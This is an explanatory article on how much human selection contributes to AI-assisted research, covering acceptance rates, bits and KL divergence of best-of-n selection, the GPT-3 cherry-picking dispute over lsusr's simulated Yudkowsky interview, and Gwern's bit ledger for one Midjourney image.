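# How much human selection contributes to AI-assisted research

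## What counts as selection when people do research with AI?

Researchers who work with AI models publish only part of what the models produce. A model can write many versions of a proof, a hypothesis or a plan for an experiment, and selection is the decision, made by a person or an automated system, about which version to keep. Selection can be trivial, as when every version is good, or it can be most of the work, and readers usually cannot tell which from the finished paper alone.

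Suppose a mathematician asks a model for 100 attempts at proving a conjecture, reads them and publishes one. The model is the *generator*. The mathematician is the *selector*, though a program, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems with a score) or a second model could fill the same role. The *acceptance rate* is the share of the generator's outputs that the selector would keep. If four of the attempts were sound and the mathematician would have accepted any of them, but published the one they liked best, the rate is 4%. The *denominator* is the number of attempts, including failures, behind the reported success. It is 100 if the mathematician tried the model only on this conjecture. If they had already tried it on nine others, with 100 failed attempts at each, the denominator is 1,000, and a reader who hears only about the last 100 will greatly overestimate the model.

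How the selector decides what to keep also matters. A *verifier* is a procedure that mechanically decides whether an output is correct, and mathematics has good ones. One example is Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows. An accepted proof is valid regardless of how many attempts came before it. Lean does not check whether the theorem was worth proving, or whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper.

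In most research, the selector goes by a score that is partly luck. If 100 programs guess at random on ten true-or-false questions, the best of them has about a two-in-three chance of getting nine or ten right, even though it is no better than the rest. A *held-out test*, which is an evaluation that played no part in the choice, would show this. On ten fresh questions, the winning program would get five right on average.

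The usual unit for the size of a choice is the *bit*. One bit is what a person learns by seeing how a fair coin landed, which narrows two possibilities to one. Three flips have eight possible outcomes, so choosing one draft from eight takes three bits. Choosing one attempt from 100 takes a little under seven. Because each bit halves the set of possibilities, even choosing one output from a million takes only about 20 bits.

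### Four points at which people choose

People pick the problem, the direction or prompt, the output to keep, and the result to report. Arguments about cherry-picking are mostly about the choice of output, which is the easiest to see but may not matter most.

Choosing the problem is the first kind of selection. In 2026 researchers submitted two proofs of the same result on the same day, in separate papers that both credited OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. Scientific American called the convergence striking but not entirely spontaneous. Ragavan, who wrote one paper, and Amit Sahai, a co-author of the other, had heard the same open question earlier that month at the Simons Institute, a research centre for theoretical computer science. The model may well have found the key ideas twice, but a person had already picked this question from all the open ones as worth asking.

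Choosing a prompt is also a form of selection. In *GPT-3* (2020), Arram Sabeti tested how much the prompt changes the writing of GPT-3, the text generator that OpenAI opened to some outside users that year. Sabeti kept an invented story title and author fixed and varied the line above them, from "Here is an award winning short story" down to "Here is a short story from fanfiction.net". The prose got worse in roughly the order Sabeti had expected, and the fan-fiction line brought more spelling and grammar mistakes. Sabeti was the only judge and used only five stories per prompt, so the experiment is weak evidence of the effect's size. Sabeti documented the choice of outputs better than most, printing the first five stories for every prompt and reporting that 4 of 24 tries were left out because they yielded something other than a story, such as a copyright notice.

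A bad prompt can also hide an ability completely. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who began testing GPT-3 in June 2020, cites Reynolds and McDonell's finding that the model translated French better when prompted with only the labels "French:" and "English:" than with the ten-example prompt in OpenAI's paper. Someone who tries several prompts and keeps the best one has made a selection, even if they then publish the first output.

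Choosing among outputs can be automated. OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 had a "best of" setting, which generated several completions and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This is a form of *best-of-n*, which means producing n outputs and keeping the one that ranks highest. Gwern found that the setting seemed to help with questions that have one right answer, but that it made repetitive loops and memorised verse more likely when the largest version of the model wrote poems. This makes sense, since the most probable continuation of a famous first line is the rest of the poem.

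The last choice is what to report. OpenAI was fairly open about this in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2. The company wrote that getting a good sample takes "a few tries". The model produced reasonable text about half the time on topics common in the training data and did worse on technical ones. Staff had also chosen the displayed samples by hand, which the company disclosed in a footnote as "some meta-cherry-picking". Such disclosures are rarer in mathematics, where even 100 failed attempts to settle a conjecture are not enough for a paper.

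### Editing, checking and supplying ideas

Selection leaves an output as the generator made it. Editing changes it, and after that an acceptance rate no longer describes what happened.

In September 2020 the *Guardian* ran an opinion piece and said in the headline that a robot had written the entire article. Liam Porr, a computer science student, had generated eight essays with GPT-3, and the editor Amana Fontanella-Khan had combined the parts she found most thought-provoking. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) objected that the newspaper had published neither its edits nor the eight full originals, so outsiders could not judge whether the model or the editors were mainly responsible for the result.

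Fontanella-Khan defended the method to Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece*. She argued that she had handled GPT-3 as she handles human writers, and that running just one of the essays "would have been fine". Perhaps it would have been, and it would have meant choosing one essay from eight, which is three bits of selection. But she spliced the essays into an article that GPT-3 had not produced in any of its eight tries. Readers can't tell from this article whether GPT-3 could have put the parts together itself, even though it wrote each of them.

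The note on *Language Ex Machina*, an essay generated with a later OpenAI model, describes the human contributions separately. The person who posted the essay gives the initial prompt, discloses that they curated the text with Loom (a tool that shows several possible continuations side by side), and admits to occasional small edits. Readers learn what kinds of help the model had, but not how much of each.

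Checking is finding out whether an output is right. It becomes selection when a failed check sends the output to the bin. A mathematician who asks for one proof, spends a week going through it and finds it correct has done a great deal of work without choosing between anything. (Had the proof failed, though, there would have been no paper, so anyone who reads many such papers is looking at a selected set all the same.)

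Supplying ideas is the contribution that people most easily mistake for selection. Willison (2025) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on working with GPT-5. When the model gave a wrong answer, Aaronson explained how he knew it was wrong, and after a few rounds he got something better. Someone who was only selecting would have discarded the answer and repeated the same prompt. Aaronson's explanations added mathematical knowledge to the exchange, which a count of rejected answers would not capture.

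Computer scientists now often describe their use of AI in a short note, but the human and AI contributions are still hard to separate. *Constructive Arboricity in Almost-Linear Time for Dense Graphs* (2026) describes the work by section: GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the ideas and proofs in Section 3, GPT-6 Astra helped with the results in Section 4 and the algorithms in Section 5.1, another tool helped with the prose and figures, and the researchers verified everything themselves. In *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), the ideas behind two theorems came "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra". *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) credits models with help on some proofs, and its researchers have released Lean files so that others can repeat part of the checking. None of the three notes gives the number of attempts. "Discussions"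 could mean that a person steered every step or that a person kept telling the model to try again until something worked.

### The GPT-3 cherry-picking dispute

Readers of GPT-3 texts in 2020 and 2021 had the same problem with stories and dialogues. Gwern judged a generator by how many samples one has to read to find one worth showing. A program that picks letters at random would need an astronomical number of tries to produce a page of Shakespeare. Gwern roughly estimated that a simple statistical text generator needs millions of tries to produce a coherent page, and an early neural network needs thousands. Gwern read 50 to 100 poems for each one selected with the largest GPT-2, and about five, perhaps three, with GPT-3.

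These are one reader's impressions, and the GPT-3 figure applies only "once the prompt is dialed in", so it excludes failed prompts. The reasoning still holds, because any of these generators could in principle produce the same good page. A reader can therefore infer very little about the generator from the page alone without knowing how many others the selector went through.

The argument reached its height over a joke post, *I wanted to interview Eliezer Yudkowsky but he's busy so I simulated him instead* (2021), which a blogger called lsusr published on LessWrong, the forum on rationality and AI that Yudkowsky founded. lsusr wrote the questions and GPT-3 wrote the answers, and the result reads as one conversation with one person. The simulated Yudkowsky gives advice on writing clever characters, describes cognitive biases as "temporary scaffolding" for better tools of thought and, when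 invited to break out of the simulation, replies that lsusr will have to kill him.

Several readers were very impressed, but another suspected that lsusr had written both sides or cherry-picked heavily. lsusr replied that GPT-3 wrote all the Yudkowsky lines, but that lsusr had frequently generated several and kept the best. An edit to the post now tells readers this. Asked whether that meant the best of 2, 10 or 100, lsusr had not kept count but said that it was rarely more than 10, that the first answer sometimes worked, and that changing the prompt had mattered more than discarding answers. lsusr had also cut some answers short, and had sometimes kept half an answer and let GPT-3 continue from there. GPT-3 once added the economist Robin Hanson as a third speaker unprompted, and lsusr edited him out. The process therefore mixed selection of prompts, selection of outputs and some editing,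 and lsusr did not keep the rejected outputs.

To show readers the raw material, lsusr posted five uncurated answers to each of two prompts. The replies to the opening greeting are short and mostly passable ("I am a simulation of me, yes"). The second prompt was a longer remark about rationalists moving from lists of biases to tools for finding the truth, and the answers to it vary a lot. One is the single word "Yes", one describes a grand unified theory of rationality as correct but utterly useless, and another drifts onto the subject of notecards. A reader pointed out that the scaffolding answer from the published interview is not among them. Because lsusr generated these ten answers afresh, they can't be used to work out the original acceptance rate. They do suggest that GPT-3 needed little help to sound fluent but more to stay on the subject.

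Choosing among a model's answers at every turn can help it a great deal. Suppose half of GPT-3's answers were good enough to keep. Without selection, the chance of ten good answers in a row would be 1 in 1,024. A person who discarded each bad answer as it appeared would need about 20 tries to get ten good ones. Each kept answer also becomes part of the prompt for the next, so the model continues from a better conversation than it would have produced alone. One reader felt misled because GPT-3 was known to lose coherence over long stretches, and a person's choices had hidden that flaw.

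Not everyone agreed that lsusr owed an explanation. One commenter assumed that any GPT-3 text was cherry-picked unless the poster said otherwise, and doubted that a disclaimer was worth adding every time. Another thought the number of tries mattered for posts meant as evidence about GPT-3 but not for posts meant as fun, and took this one for a bit of both. A third proposed a protocol for counting the selector's choices in bits. Relying on common knowledge works for readers who have experience with GPT-3. One commenter who had written with it had assumed between 3 and 15 iterations per segment, which is close to what lsusr remembered. Readers without that experience could not correct for the selection, and some of them concluded that GPT-3 could do something it could not.

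### Claims that AI did research by itself

Little depended on the interview, but the same gap in the record matters more when the text is a research result and someone claims that AI produced it alone. A hand-picked success is good evidence that a generator can produce such a thing, at least when the number of attempts is modest. Gwern makes a related point in the model's defence, which is that samples can prove that knowledge is present but not that it is absent, since the prompt may have caused a failure. Whether the generator could have done the research without people is a separate question, and the answer depends on who or what chose the result.

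Suppose two research groups each have the 100 proof attempts from the earlier example, one of which is correct. In the first group, the model writes its attempts in Lean, and the checker rejects the 99 incorrect ones overnight. The second group has no verifier, so an expert spends an hour reading each attempt. Both groups use the same generator and have the same acceptance rate, but the second group couldn't identify the correct proof without the expert. Only the first group has automated the search for a proof, and even there a person chose the conjecture and checked that the formal statement was the right one.

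A better generator would save the second group a great deal of time, but an expert would still have to read the proofs. At an acceptance rate of one in three, the expert would expect to read for three hours before finding a correct proof.

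## How many bits does a choice among outputs add?

Selection adds log₂(1/p) bits to each output kept, where p is the acceptance rate. An expert who accepts one proof in three therefore adds about 1.6 bits to each proof they keep, and a Lean checker that accepts one attempt in 100 adds about 6.6 bits. This is the simplest way to measure selection, but another reasonable method can give a figure that differs by more than a factor of two for the same choice.

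### Keeping whatever is good enough

Each output a generator could write in answer to a prompt has some probability. If a selector accepts only outputs whose probabilities add up to p, those outputs go from a share p of the total to all of it, so each becomes 1/p times as common. The expert accepts one proof in three, so any given correct proof is three times as common among the proofs they keep as among the proofs the model writes.

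The base-2 logarithm of this factor gives the number of bits. A factor of 2 is one bit, a factor of 25 (an acceptance rate of 4%) is 4.64 bits, and a factor of 100 is 6.64 bits. Logarithms are convenient because the factors of successive selections multiply, so their bits add. A mathematician who discards half the drafts as unreadable, and then three-quarters of the rest as wrong, keeps one in eight. The first selection adds one bit and the second adds two, for a total of three.

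*KL divergence* extends the calculation to selectors who shift the odds without ruling anything out. It measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, in this case the distribution of outputs after selection from the one before. It is the average, over all surviving outputs, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection made each one more common. If the selector only accepts or rejects, the factor is always 1/p, so the average is again log₂(1/p). With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, which is 1.44 bits. Hilton and Gao, in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), treated this divergence as the amount of optimisation a selector has applied.

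Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring "optimization power" in bits. The measure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outcomes divided by the number at least as good as the one achieved. Reaching the second-best of eight outcomes takes two bits, because two of the eight, or one in four, are at least that good. Yudkowsky thought nobody could calculate this exactly for most real problems, and offered it as a standard for rougher methods to aim at.

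The number of bits depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with random letters, any readable page represents thousands of bits. For AI-assisted work, the natural baseline is what the generator produces without a selector, which gives much smaller numbers. Gwern selected one of every 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems, which is 5.6 to 6.6 bits, and one of every three to five GPT-3 poems, which is 1.6 to 2.3 bits. If Gwern's standards stayed the same, the selector contributed roughly four fewer bits per poem with the better model. A figure in bits is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the generator and the prompt.

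In practice the selector doesn't know p and has to estimate it from the number of tries. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to do this. If the first acceptable output is try number M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M−1) is an estimate, correct on average, of the information the choice adds in nats. Success on the fourth try gives 1.83 nats, or 2.6 bits, and success on the first try gives zero.

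A single run gives an imprecise estimate, though. When acceptable outputs are rare, the estimate has a standard deviation of nearly two bits, so a researcher who succeeds on the first try may have a generator that usually needs ten. The method also assumes that the tries are independent and that the standard stays fixed. If a tired selector lowers the standard at try 40, p rises partway through the run.

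### Naming one output out of n

The selector often picks one draft from a batch. If there are four drafts, the answers to two yes-or-no questions are enough to tell a colleague which one was picked, so the message takes at most two bits. For n drafts, it takes at most log₂(n) bits.

The mathematician who got four sound proofs from 100 attempts and published one of them added 6.64 bits. Narrowing the 100 attempts to the four sound ones accounts for 4.64 bits, and picking one of the four accounts for the other two.

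The message can be much shorter if the colleague can see the drafts and guess which one was chosen. If three of four images show mangled hands and the fourth does not, the colleague already knows which image the selector kept, and the message carries almost no information. If the colleague could guess right 85% of the time, and the other three images were equally likely the rest of the time, the choice would carry 0.85 bits on average. Most real choices are probably partly predictable, since people tend to agree on what is obviously bad and disagree on what is best.

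The KL divergence is also at most log₂(n), however the selector chooses. An output can be chosen only if it is in the batch, and drawing n drafts instead of one makes it at most n times as likely to be there. No selection rule can therefore raise an output's probability by more than a factor of n.

### Taking the best of n

Best-of-n does not reach this ceiling, and a short calculation gives the exact figure. Each possible output has a percentile u between 0 and 1, the share of the generator's outputs that the selector ranks below it. If there are no ties, a random output is equally likely to land at any percentile. This follows from the definition of a percentile, so it holds for any kind of output.

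The best of n drafts falls below percentile u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative of this probability, n·uⁿ⁻¹, is how many times as common an output at percentile u becomes when the selector keeps only the best of n. For best-of-4, an output at the top becomes four times as common, one at the 90th percentile 2.9 times as common, and one at the median half as common.

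The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning drafts. The logarithm of n·uⁿ⁻¹ is ln(n) + (n−1)·ln(u), and the average of ln(u) over the winners is −1/n. Putting this in gives

KL divergence = ln(n) − (n−1)/n nats.

Dividing by ln(2), which is about 0.693, converts the result to bits.

| Drafts (n) | Naming one of n, in bits | KL divergence of best-of-n, in nats | KL divergence of best-of-n, in bits |
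|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 1.84 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 3.62 | 5.22 |

The naming count is higher because it treats every winner as if it came from the very top of the generator's range, and many don't. The best of four random drafts falls outside the generator's top quarter 32% of the time, because all four can be mediocre. The two columns differ by at most 1.44 bits, which matters a lot for a choice among four drafts and much less for a choice among thousands.

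A selector could instead keep generating drafts until one falls in the top quarter. This person also reads four drafts on average, but adds the full two bits because they reject every draft below the top quarter. Their pick would beat a fresh draft from the same generator 87.5% of the time, against 80% for the best of four. Beirami and colleagues studied both methods and found that best-of-n wins more often at a given divergence, while the fixed threshold gives higher quality for a given number of drafts.

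Either way, each extra bit roughly doubles the number of drafts needed. OpenAI calculated that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats (14.4 bits), about as far as the company had been able to push reinforcement learning on summarisation before the summaries started to get worse. At a minute per sample, a person would need 1,000 hours to read that many. A program that checks each one in a fraction of a second could handle them easily, so very large bit counts from a single round of selection usually point to an automated selector.

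### When the best-of-n formula is too high

Many papers have used ln(n) − (n−1)/n as the exact divergence. OpenAI had stated this formula for distributions without "point masses", where no single output has a probability above zero. Language models don't meet this condition, because there are finitely many texts of a given length, so some must have a probability above zero. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound for language models.

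Their simplest example is a generator with two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. The best of n drafts is good unless all n are bad, so its chance of being good is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. For n = 4, the true divergence is 0.66 bits, compared with 0.92 from the formula. For n = 100, the formula gives 5.22 bits, but the true divergence is just under 1 bit. Selection can't make the good output more than twice as common, because its probability was already one half.

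The excess arises because the derivation above treats different points within an output's share of the percentile scale as different outputs. An output with a probability of 10%, for example, occupies a tenth of the scale, but readers see the same text wherever in that tenth the draw fell. Merging outcomes can lower a KL divergence but never raise it. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, used this principle to give a different proof of the same bound, along with similar bounds for other measures of the distance between distributions. According to Beirami and colleagues, Mroueh's version also covers generators with continuous outputs, such as image diffusion models.

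For long texts the correction is tiny. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the generator's most likely output. If no single version of a two-page proof has a probability above one in a billion, the error for n = 100 is at most 0.00002 nats. The error can be much larger for short answers. When the team tested a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts that included "What is the capital of France?", the formula was clearly too high even at around 20 samples. They also proposed a better estimate, based on the probability that the model assigned to the winning output. Researchers who run their own models could easily record this probability.

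Ties matter more for research. A verifier only accepts or rejects, so all correct proofs tie for first place and all incorrect ones tie for last. Suppose that one attempt in 100 passes Lean and the researcher generates 100 attempts. About 37% of such batches contain no valid proof. If the researcher had to keep something from every batch, picking at random among ties, the divergence would be only 3.3 bits. In practice, the researcher would publish nothing from a batch with no valid proof and try again. Every published proof is then valid, and the selection is back to log₂(100), or 6.64 bits, because it now includes the discarded batches. With a verifier, the acceptance rate is therefore the number to report, and the batch size is mostly a matter of convenience.

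Human rankings cause a milder problem because they can be inconsistent. A person who prefers draft A to draft B in the morning may reverse the order after lunch. An inconsistent selector moves the distribution less than the formula gives, so the formula again overstates the selection.

### Choosing again and again along one text

So far the selector has judged complete outputs, but people who write with language models often choose a paragraph, ask for several continuations, choose one, and repeat. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes models such as GPT-3 as "multiverse generators". The same opening can continue in many ways, each continuation can branch again, and a curator chooses one path through the tree.

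If the curator picks the best of four paragraphs in each of ten rounds, recording the choices takes at most two bits per round, or 20 in total. By the KL formula, each round adds 0.92 bits, for a total of about 9.2. The curator reads only 40 paragraphs in this process. To move the distribution equally far by choosing among finished ten-paragraph texts, they would have to generate about 1,600 texts and keep the best.

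In the earlier example of ten good GPT-3 answers in a row, half the answers were good enough, so each accepted answer adds one bit, for a total of ten. For lsusr's own interview, the record supports only a rough upper limit. lsusr rarely chose from more than ten answers. If every answer had been the best of ten, each would have added at most 3.3 bits by the naming count and 2.0 bits by the KL formula.

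The bits from successive rounds of selection add because the probabilities multiply. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first paragraph times the probability of each later paragraph given those before it. Selection raises each of these probabilities by some factor, and the logarithms of the factors add. Beirami and colleagues proved the corresponding bound for best-of-n selection applied block by block, which is the expected number of blocks times [ln(n) − (n−1)/n].

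This works only if each round draws its candidates independently from the generator's own continuations of the text kept so far. An interface that deliberately shows four very different options breaks this condition, so only the naming count applies. If the number of candidates varies between rounds, each round's bits are calculated separately and then added. Text that the curator types also adds bits. A phrase that the generator would have written one time in 1,000 adds about ten, as much as the KL formula gives for 11 rounds of best-of-4. Cutting an answer short, as lsusr sometimes did, would also have to be counted, because the curator chooses where to cut.

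The condition people break most often is that the curator must not go back. Suppose someone writes a four-paragraph story by best-of-4, for a total of at most eight bits. Still unsure about the last paragraph, they generate 100 more versions of it, like none of them better, and publish the story as it was. Some curators would report eight bits, since that is the length of the path to the published text. Readers of curated GPT-3 stories have objected to this way of counting, with good reason, because the curator would have used any of the 100 versions that was better. The last paragraph is therefore the best of 104 and accounts for up to 6.7 bits, which brings the maximum total to 12.7.

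A divergence describes the whole procedure, including what the curator would have done if the results had been different, so someone who knows only the published path can't calculate it. This is true even though GPT-3 deserves credit for producing that paragraph within the first four tries, which is the defence of the lower number.

### Paying for choices by halves

A commenter on lsusr's interview proposed judging how impressive GPT-3's texts are by the KL divergence between what GPT-3 generates on its own and what ends up in blog posts. To estimate this while writing, the writer divides the possible continuations into two halves, each with a total probability of 50%. The writer then either chooses a half, which adds one bit, or flips a coin to pick one, which adds none, and repeats this until the text is finished.

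Flipping a coin to pick a half adds no bits, because each half has the same 50% chance under the coin as it had under the generator. Choosing a half doubles the probability of everything in it, as an acceptance rate of one half does, and so adds one bit. A writer who goes through 30 divisions, choosing three times and flipping a coin 27 times, makes the final text eight times as likely as it was under the generator, which adds three bits.

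However, the writer has to accept the result of the coin flip. Someone who keeps flipping until they get the half they wanted has made a choice, which adds the full bit. Even allowing one second flip when they dislike the first result raises the chance of the preferred half from 50% to 75%, a divergence of 0.19 bits.

Nobody can divide all possible paragraphs into equal halves by hand, so the commenter also gave a practical version. The writer generates three paragraphs, then either picks one or returns to the previous position. Each choice among these four options counts as two bits. Unlike a count of the published path alone, this count includes retreats. The writer who tried 100 more versions of the last paragraph would have had to count 34 batches of three, or 68 bits, far more than the 6.7 bits that a choice among 104 versions can add. The practical version therefore gives a safe upper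 limit for a short search but a very loose one for a long search.

Payment in halves covers only what happens after the prompt, so lsusr's work on the prompts would not appear in the count.

### Gwern's ledger for one image

In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (2025), Gwern tried to count all the information that went into a picture, including the prompt. The picture, made with the image generator Midjourney for the error page of Gwern's website, shows a staring eye in a jar inside a damaged alchemist's circle. It accompanies the quotation "The Great Work goes on", and Gwern left the choice of quotation out of the count.

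| Choice | How Gwern counted it | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | more than 9,000 ratings that taught Midjourney Gwern's taste | 13 |
| Style reference | one of probably fewer than 1,000 | 9 |
| Text prompt | about 40 characters at under 0.5 bits each | 20 |
| Selection | 5 to 10 rounds of best-of-4 at under 2 bits each | 20 |
| Inpainting (erasing and regenerating part of the image) | about one-ninth of the image | 2.1 |
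| Upscaling | one of two modes | 1 |
| Total | | 65 |

Three of the entries are slightly lower than the logarithms they are based on. Choosing one option from 9,000 adds 13.1 bits, one from 1,000 adds 10.0, and one from nine adds 3.2. Correcting them raises the total to about 67, which makes no difference to an estimate this rough.

Gwern calls all the numbers upper bounds because the choices were probably quite predictable. Gwern had seen the style reference on Twitter, and popular styles are easier to guess than a random pick from 1,000. People who write image prompts use a narrow vocabulary, so a prompt about alchemy may contain well under half a bit per character. The selection entry uses the highest number of rounds and assumes that nobody could have guessed any of the choices. The KL formula gives 4.6 to 9.2 bits for five to ten rounds of best-of-4. The part of a picture that needs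 inpainting is usually the part that looks wrong, so an observer could often have identified it. The choice of upscaling mode adds a full bit only if Gwern was equally likely to use either mode.

The personalisation entry is harder to defend as a bound. Naming one rating out of 9,000 takes 13 bits, but Gwern gave all 9,000 ratings, and if each was a choice between two images, together they could carry up to 9,000 bits. Most surely repeated information from earlier ratings, and only some of what the system learned can have mattered for a picture of an eye in a jar. Thirteen bits may well be about right, but it is a guess. Gwern also uses the same ratings for every picture, so it isn't obvious how much of their information to count towards this one.

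Even with these doubts, the ledger shows that the choice among outputs may be a small part of the total, at most 20 of the 65 bits. The ratings, the style and the prompt account for 42, although the prompt is not entirely separate from selection, since Gwern added phrases to it as he went to steer the results.

Gwern thinks that a better model would make many of the remaining bits unnecessary. Gwern estimates that the selection, inpainting and upscaling steps waste about 25 bits, because many of the rejected images were malformed, incoherent or beside the point, and a good generator would not have produced them. Gwern argues that a perfect model could reach the same picture in fewer than 30 rounds of best-of-4 with no other input. Thirty rounds would be 60 bits at the full two bits per round. A perfect model could get the full two bits by dividing the remaining possibilities into four equally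 likely groups and showing one picture from each, much as the commenter's halving protocol does with two. Choosing among four random samples would give less, as the KL formula shows.

Counting bits doesn't show whether a bit from the prompt is worth as much as a bit from rejecting mangled hands, and effort is clearly not proportional to bits. Gwern compares the picture of the eye in the jar with a typical blog illustration, which is the first result from a prompt of one to three words and contains fewer than ten bits. The eye in the jar has about six times as many bits but, by Gwern's estimate, took closer to 100 times as much time and effort.

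## Do bits measure how much the selector contributed?

Bits measure how strongly a selector filtered a generator's outputs, which is only part of what people mean by contribution. A choice can carry many bits without making the result better, and a program can sometimes make the same choice as an expert. The way to find out whether a particular selector mattered is to replace them and see how much worse the results get.

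### The random typist

If a typist hits keys at random on a keyboard with 27 keys, one for each letter and one for the space, each keystroke carries log₂(27), or about 4.755, bits. Any particular text of 1,000 characters therefore has about one chance in 2⁴⁷⁵⁵ of appearing. Someone who searched the typist's pages until they found that text would have supplied all of its information, about 4,755 bits.

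Now suppose that a language model writes an acceptable 1,000-character proof once in 100 tries. Selection adds only 6.64 bits, because nearly everything the model writes at least resembles a proof. The model clearly did far more than the typist, but it means very little to credit the model with the other 4,748 bits, or 99.9% of the work.

One problem is that the typist had to produce one particular text, whereas a mathematician would accept a correct proof in many different wordings. Biologists face the same problem with molecules, since many different sequences can do the same job. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure called functional information, which Jack Szostak and coworkers developed. It is the log₂(1/p) of the previous section, where p is the share of all possible configurations that work well enough. If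 2³⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 characters would be acceptable proofs, the typist needs 4,455 bits instead of 4,755.

The number 2³⁰⁰ is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Even the number of texts that would pass as English is uncertain. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) cites Claude Shannon's classic estimate that printed English carries about one bit per character. At that rate, there are roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ plausible English texts of 1,000 characters, and getting any one of them from the typist takes about 3,755 bits. However, *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that the estimate keeps falling as a model sees more of the preceding text, even at around 10,000 characters. Lowering the estimate from 1 bit per character to 0.8 would raise the total by 200 bits, 30 times what the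 selector adds.

The other problem is the choice of a random typist as the baseline. The table compares three baselines, still assuming 2³⁰⁰ acceptable proofs.

| Baseline generator | Bits of selection it would need | Bits the model saves | Selector's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random typist | 4,455 | 4,448 | 0.15% |
| Random but plausible English | 700 | 693 | 0.95% |
| Older model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries | 13.3 | 6.64 | 50% |

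The selector did the same thing in every row, but the selector's share can take almost any value. The bits that the model saves also include what the prompt supplied and what the model learned from human mathematicians.

### Bits without value

Suppose an editor accepts only proofs whose character count ends in 00. About one proof in 100 qualifies, so the editor adds 6.64 bits, the same number as a mathematician who picks the one correct proof out of 100. But the proofs the editor accepts are no more likely to be correct than the ones the editor rejects.

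This is a good objection to treating bits as a measure of value, but bits do limit how much value selection can add. If one draft in 20 is correct and a selector keeps one in three, at most 15% of the kept drafts can be correct, because keeping a third of the drafts can at most triple the share that are correct. A low bit count therefore means that choosing among outputs did little to improve them. When the count is high, readers still need to know what the selector was looking for, because bits only measure how selective they were.

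### When a program could make the same choice

In the earlier example of two research groups, the Lean checker and the expert add the same 6.64 bits, although the expert spends 100 hours reading and has years of training. If bits measured contribution, the expert would have contributed no more than a program anyone can download.

Equal bits are correct as a measure of the generator, which needed equally strong filtering in both groups, but they don't show whether the research needed an expert. One way to tell is to ask which part of the selection a program could have done. Suppose that 90 of the expert's 100 drafts contain algebra mistakes that existing software would catch, and that only the expert can tell which of the other ten is correct. Rejecting the 90 accounts for 3.3 bits, which software could have supplied with little effort, and choosing among the remaining ten accounts for the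 3.3 bits that required the expert.

Even the free bits depend on human work, because people wrote the software and decided what it should check. They did this before the model produced anything, so a count of choices among its outputs leaves that work out.

### Contributions that depend on each other

*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a guide to using AI for research in information theory, points out that a largely AI-generated argument may depend on a crucial human correction. It adds that in a long interactive collaboration, the contributions may be too intertwined for anyone to work out who developed what.

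The difficulty remains even with a complete record. Suppose a model proves a lemma once in 1,000 tries with a plain prompt and once in ten tries with an expert's prompt. A selector who can recognise a correct proof reads up to ten drafts. The chances of ending up with a correct proof are:

| | First draft only | Selector reads ten drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expert's prompt | 10% | 65% |

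The success rate is 65% with both the selector and the expert's prompt. It would fall by 55 percentage points without the selector and by 64 without the prompt. These losses add up to 119 points, more than the success rate itself, because most of the successes need both contributions and are therefore counted twice.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to make the numbers add up. It credits each contributor with its average effect over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Here the selector gets 28 points and the prompt gets 37. This is a reasonable convention, but nobody could prove that crediting the prompt first is wrong.

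Bits can be added together, but that doesn't avoid the problem, because the number credited to the selector still depends on the prompt. The expert's prompt raises the success rate per draft from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, which is 6.6 bits, and selection supplies the remaining 3.3. With the plain prompt, the same selector would have had to supply all ten bits, and would look three times as important only because the prompt was worse.

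The drop in success from removing each contributor is still meaningful. Removing the selector lowers the success rate from 65% to 10%, however anyone divides the credit. This is a good reason to report how much the success rate would fall without each contributor, and to be suspicious of papers that divide the credit into percentages.

### Quality gained

A second measure of selection is how much better the chosen output is than an average one. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 outputs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above. The returns diminish quickly, since going from 100 outputs to 1,000 adds only 0.73 standard deviations.

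These figures assume a selector who always recognises the best output. Real selectors go by an imperfect impression, which has some correlation r with true quality. If impressions and quality are jointly normal, an output that impresses the selector by one standard deviation more than average is, on average, only r standard deviations better than average. The most impressive of 100 outputs is 2.51 standard deviations above average in impressiveness, so its expected quality is r × 2.51 above average. In general,

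quality gained = r × (expected maximum of n standard normal draws) × (standard deviation of quality).

For example, suppose a model writes plans for an experiment, and their quality has a mean of 60 points and a standard deviation of 10. The table gives the average quality of the chosen plan.

| Plans to choose from | Perfect selector (r = 1) | Expert (r = 0.5) | Program (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
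| 10 | 75.4 | 67.7 | 64.6 |
| 100 | 85.1 | 72.5 | 67.5 |
| 1,000 | 92.4 | 76.2 | 69.7 |

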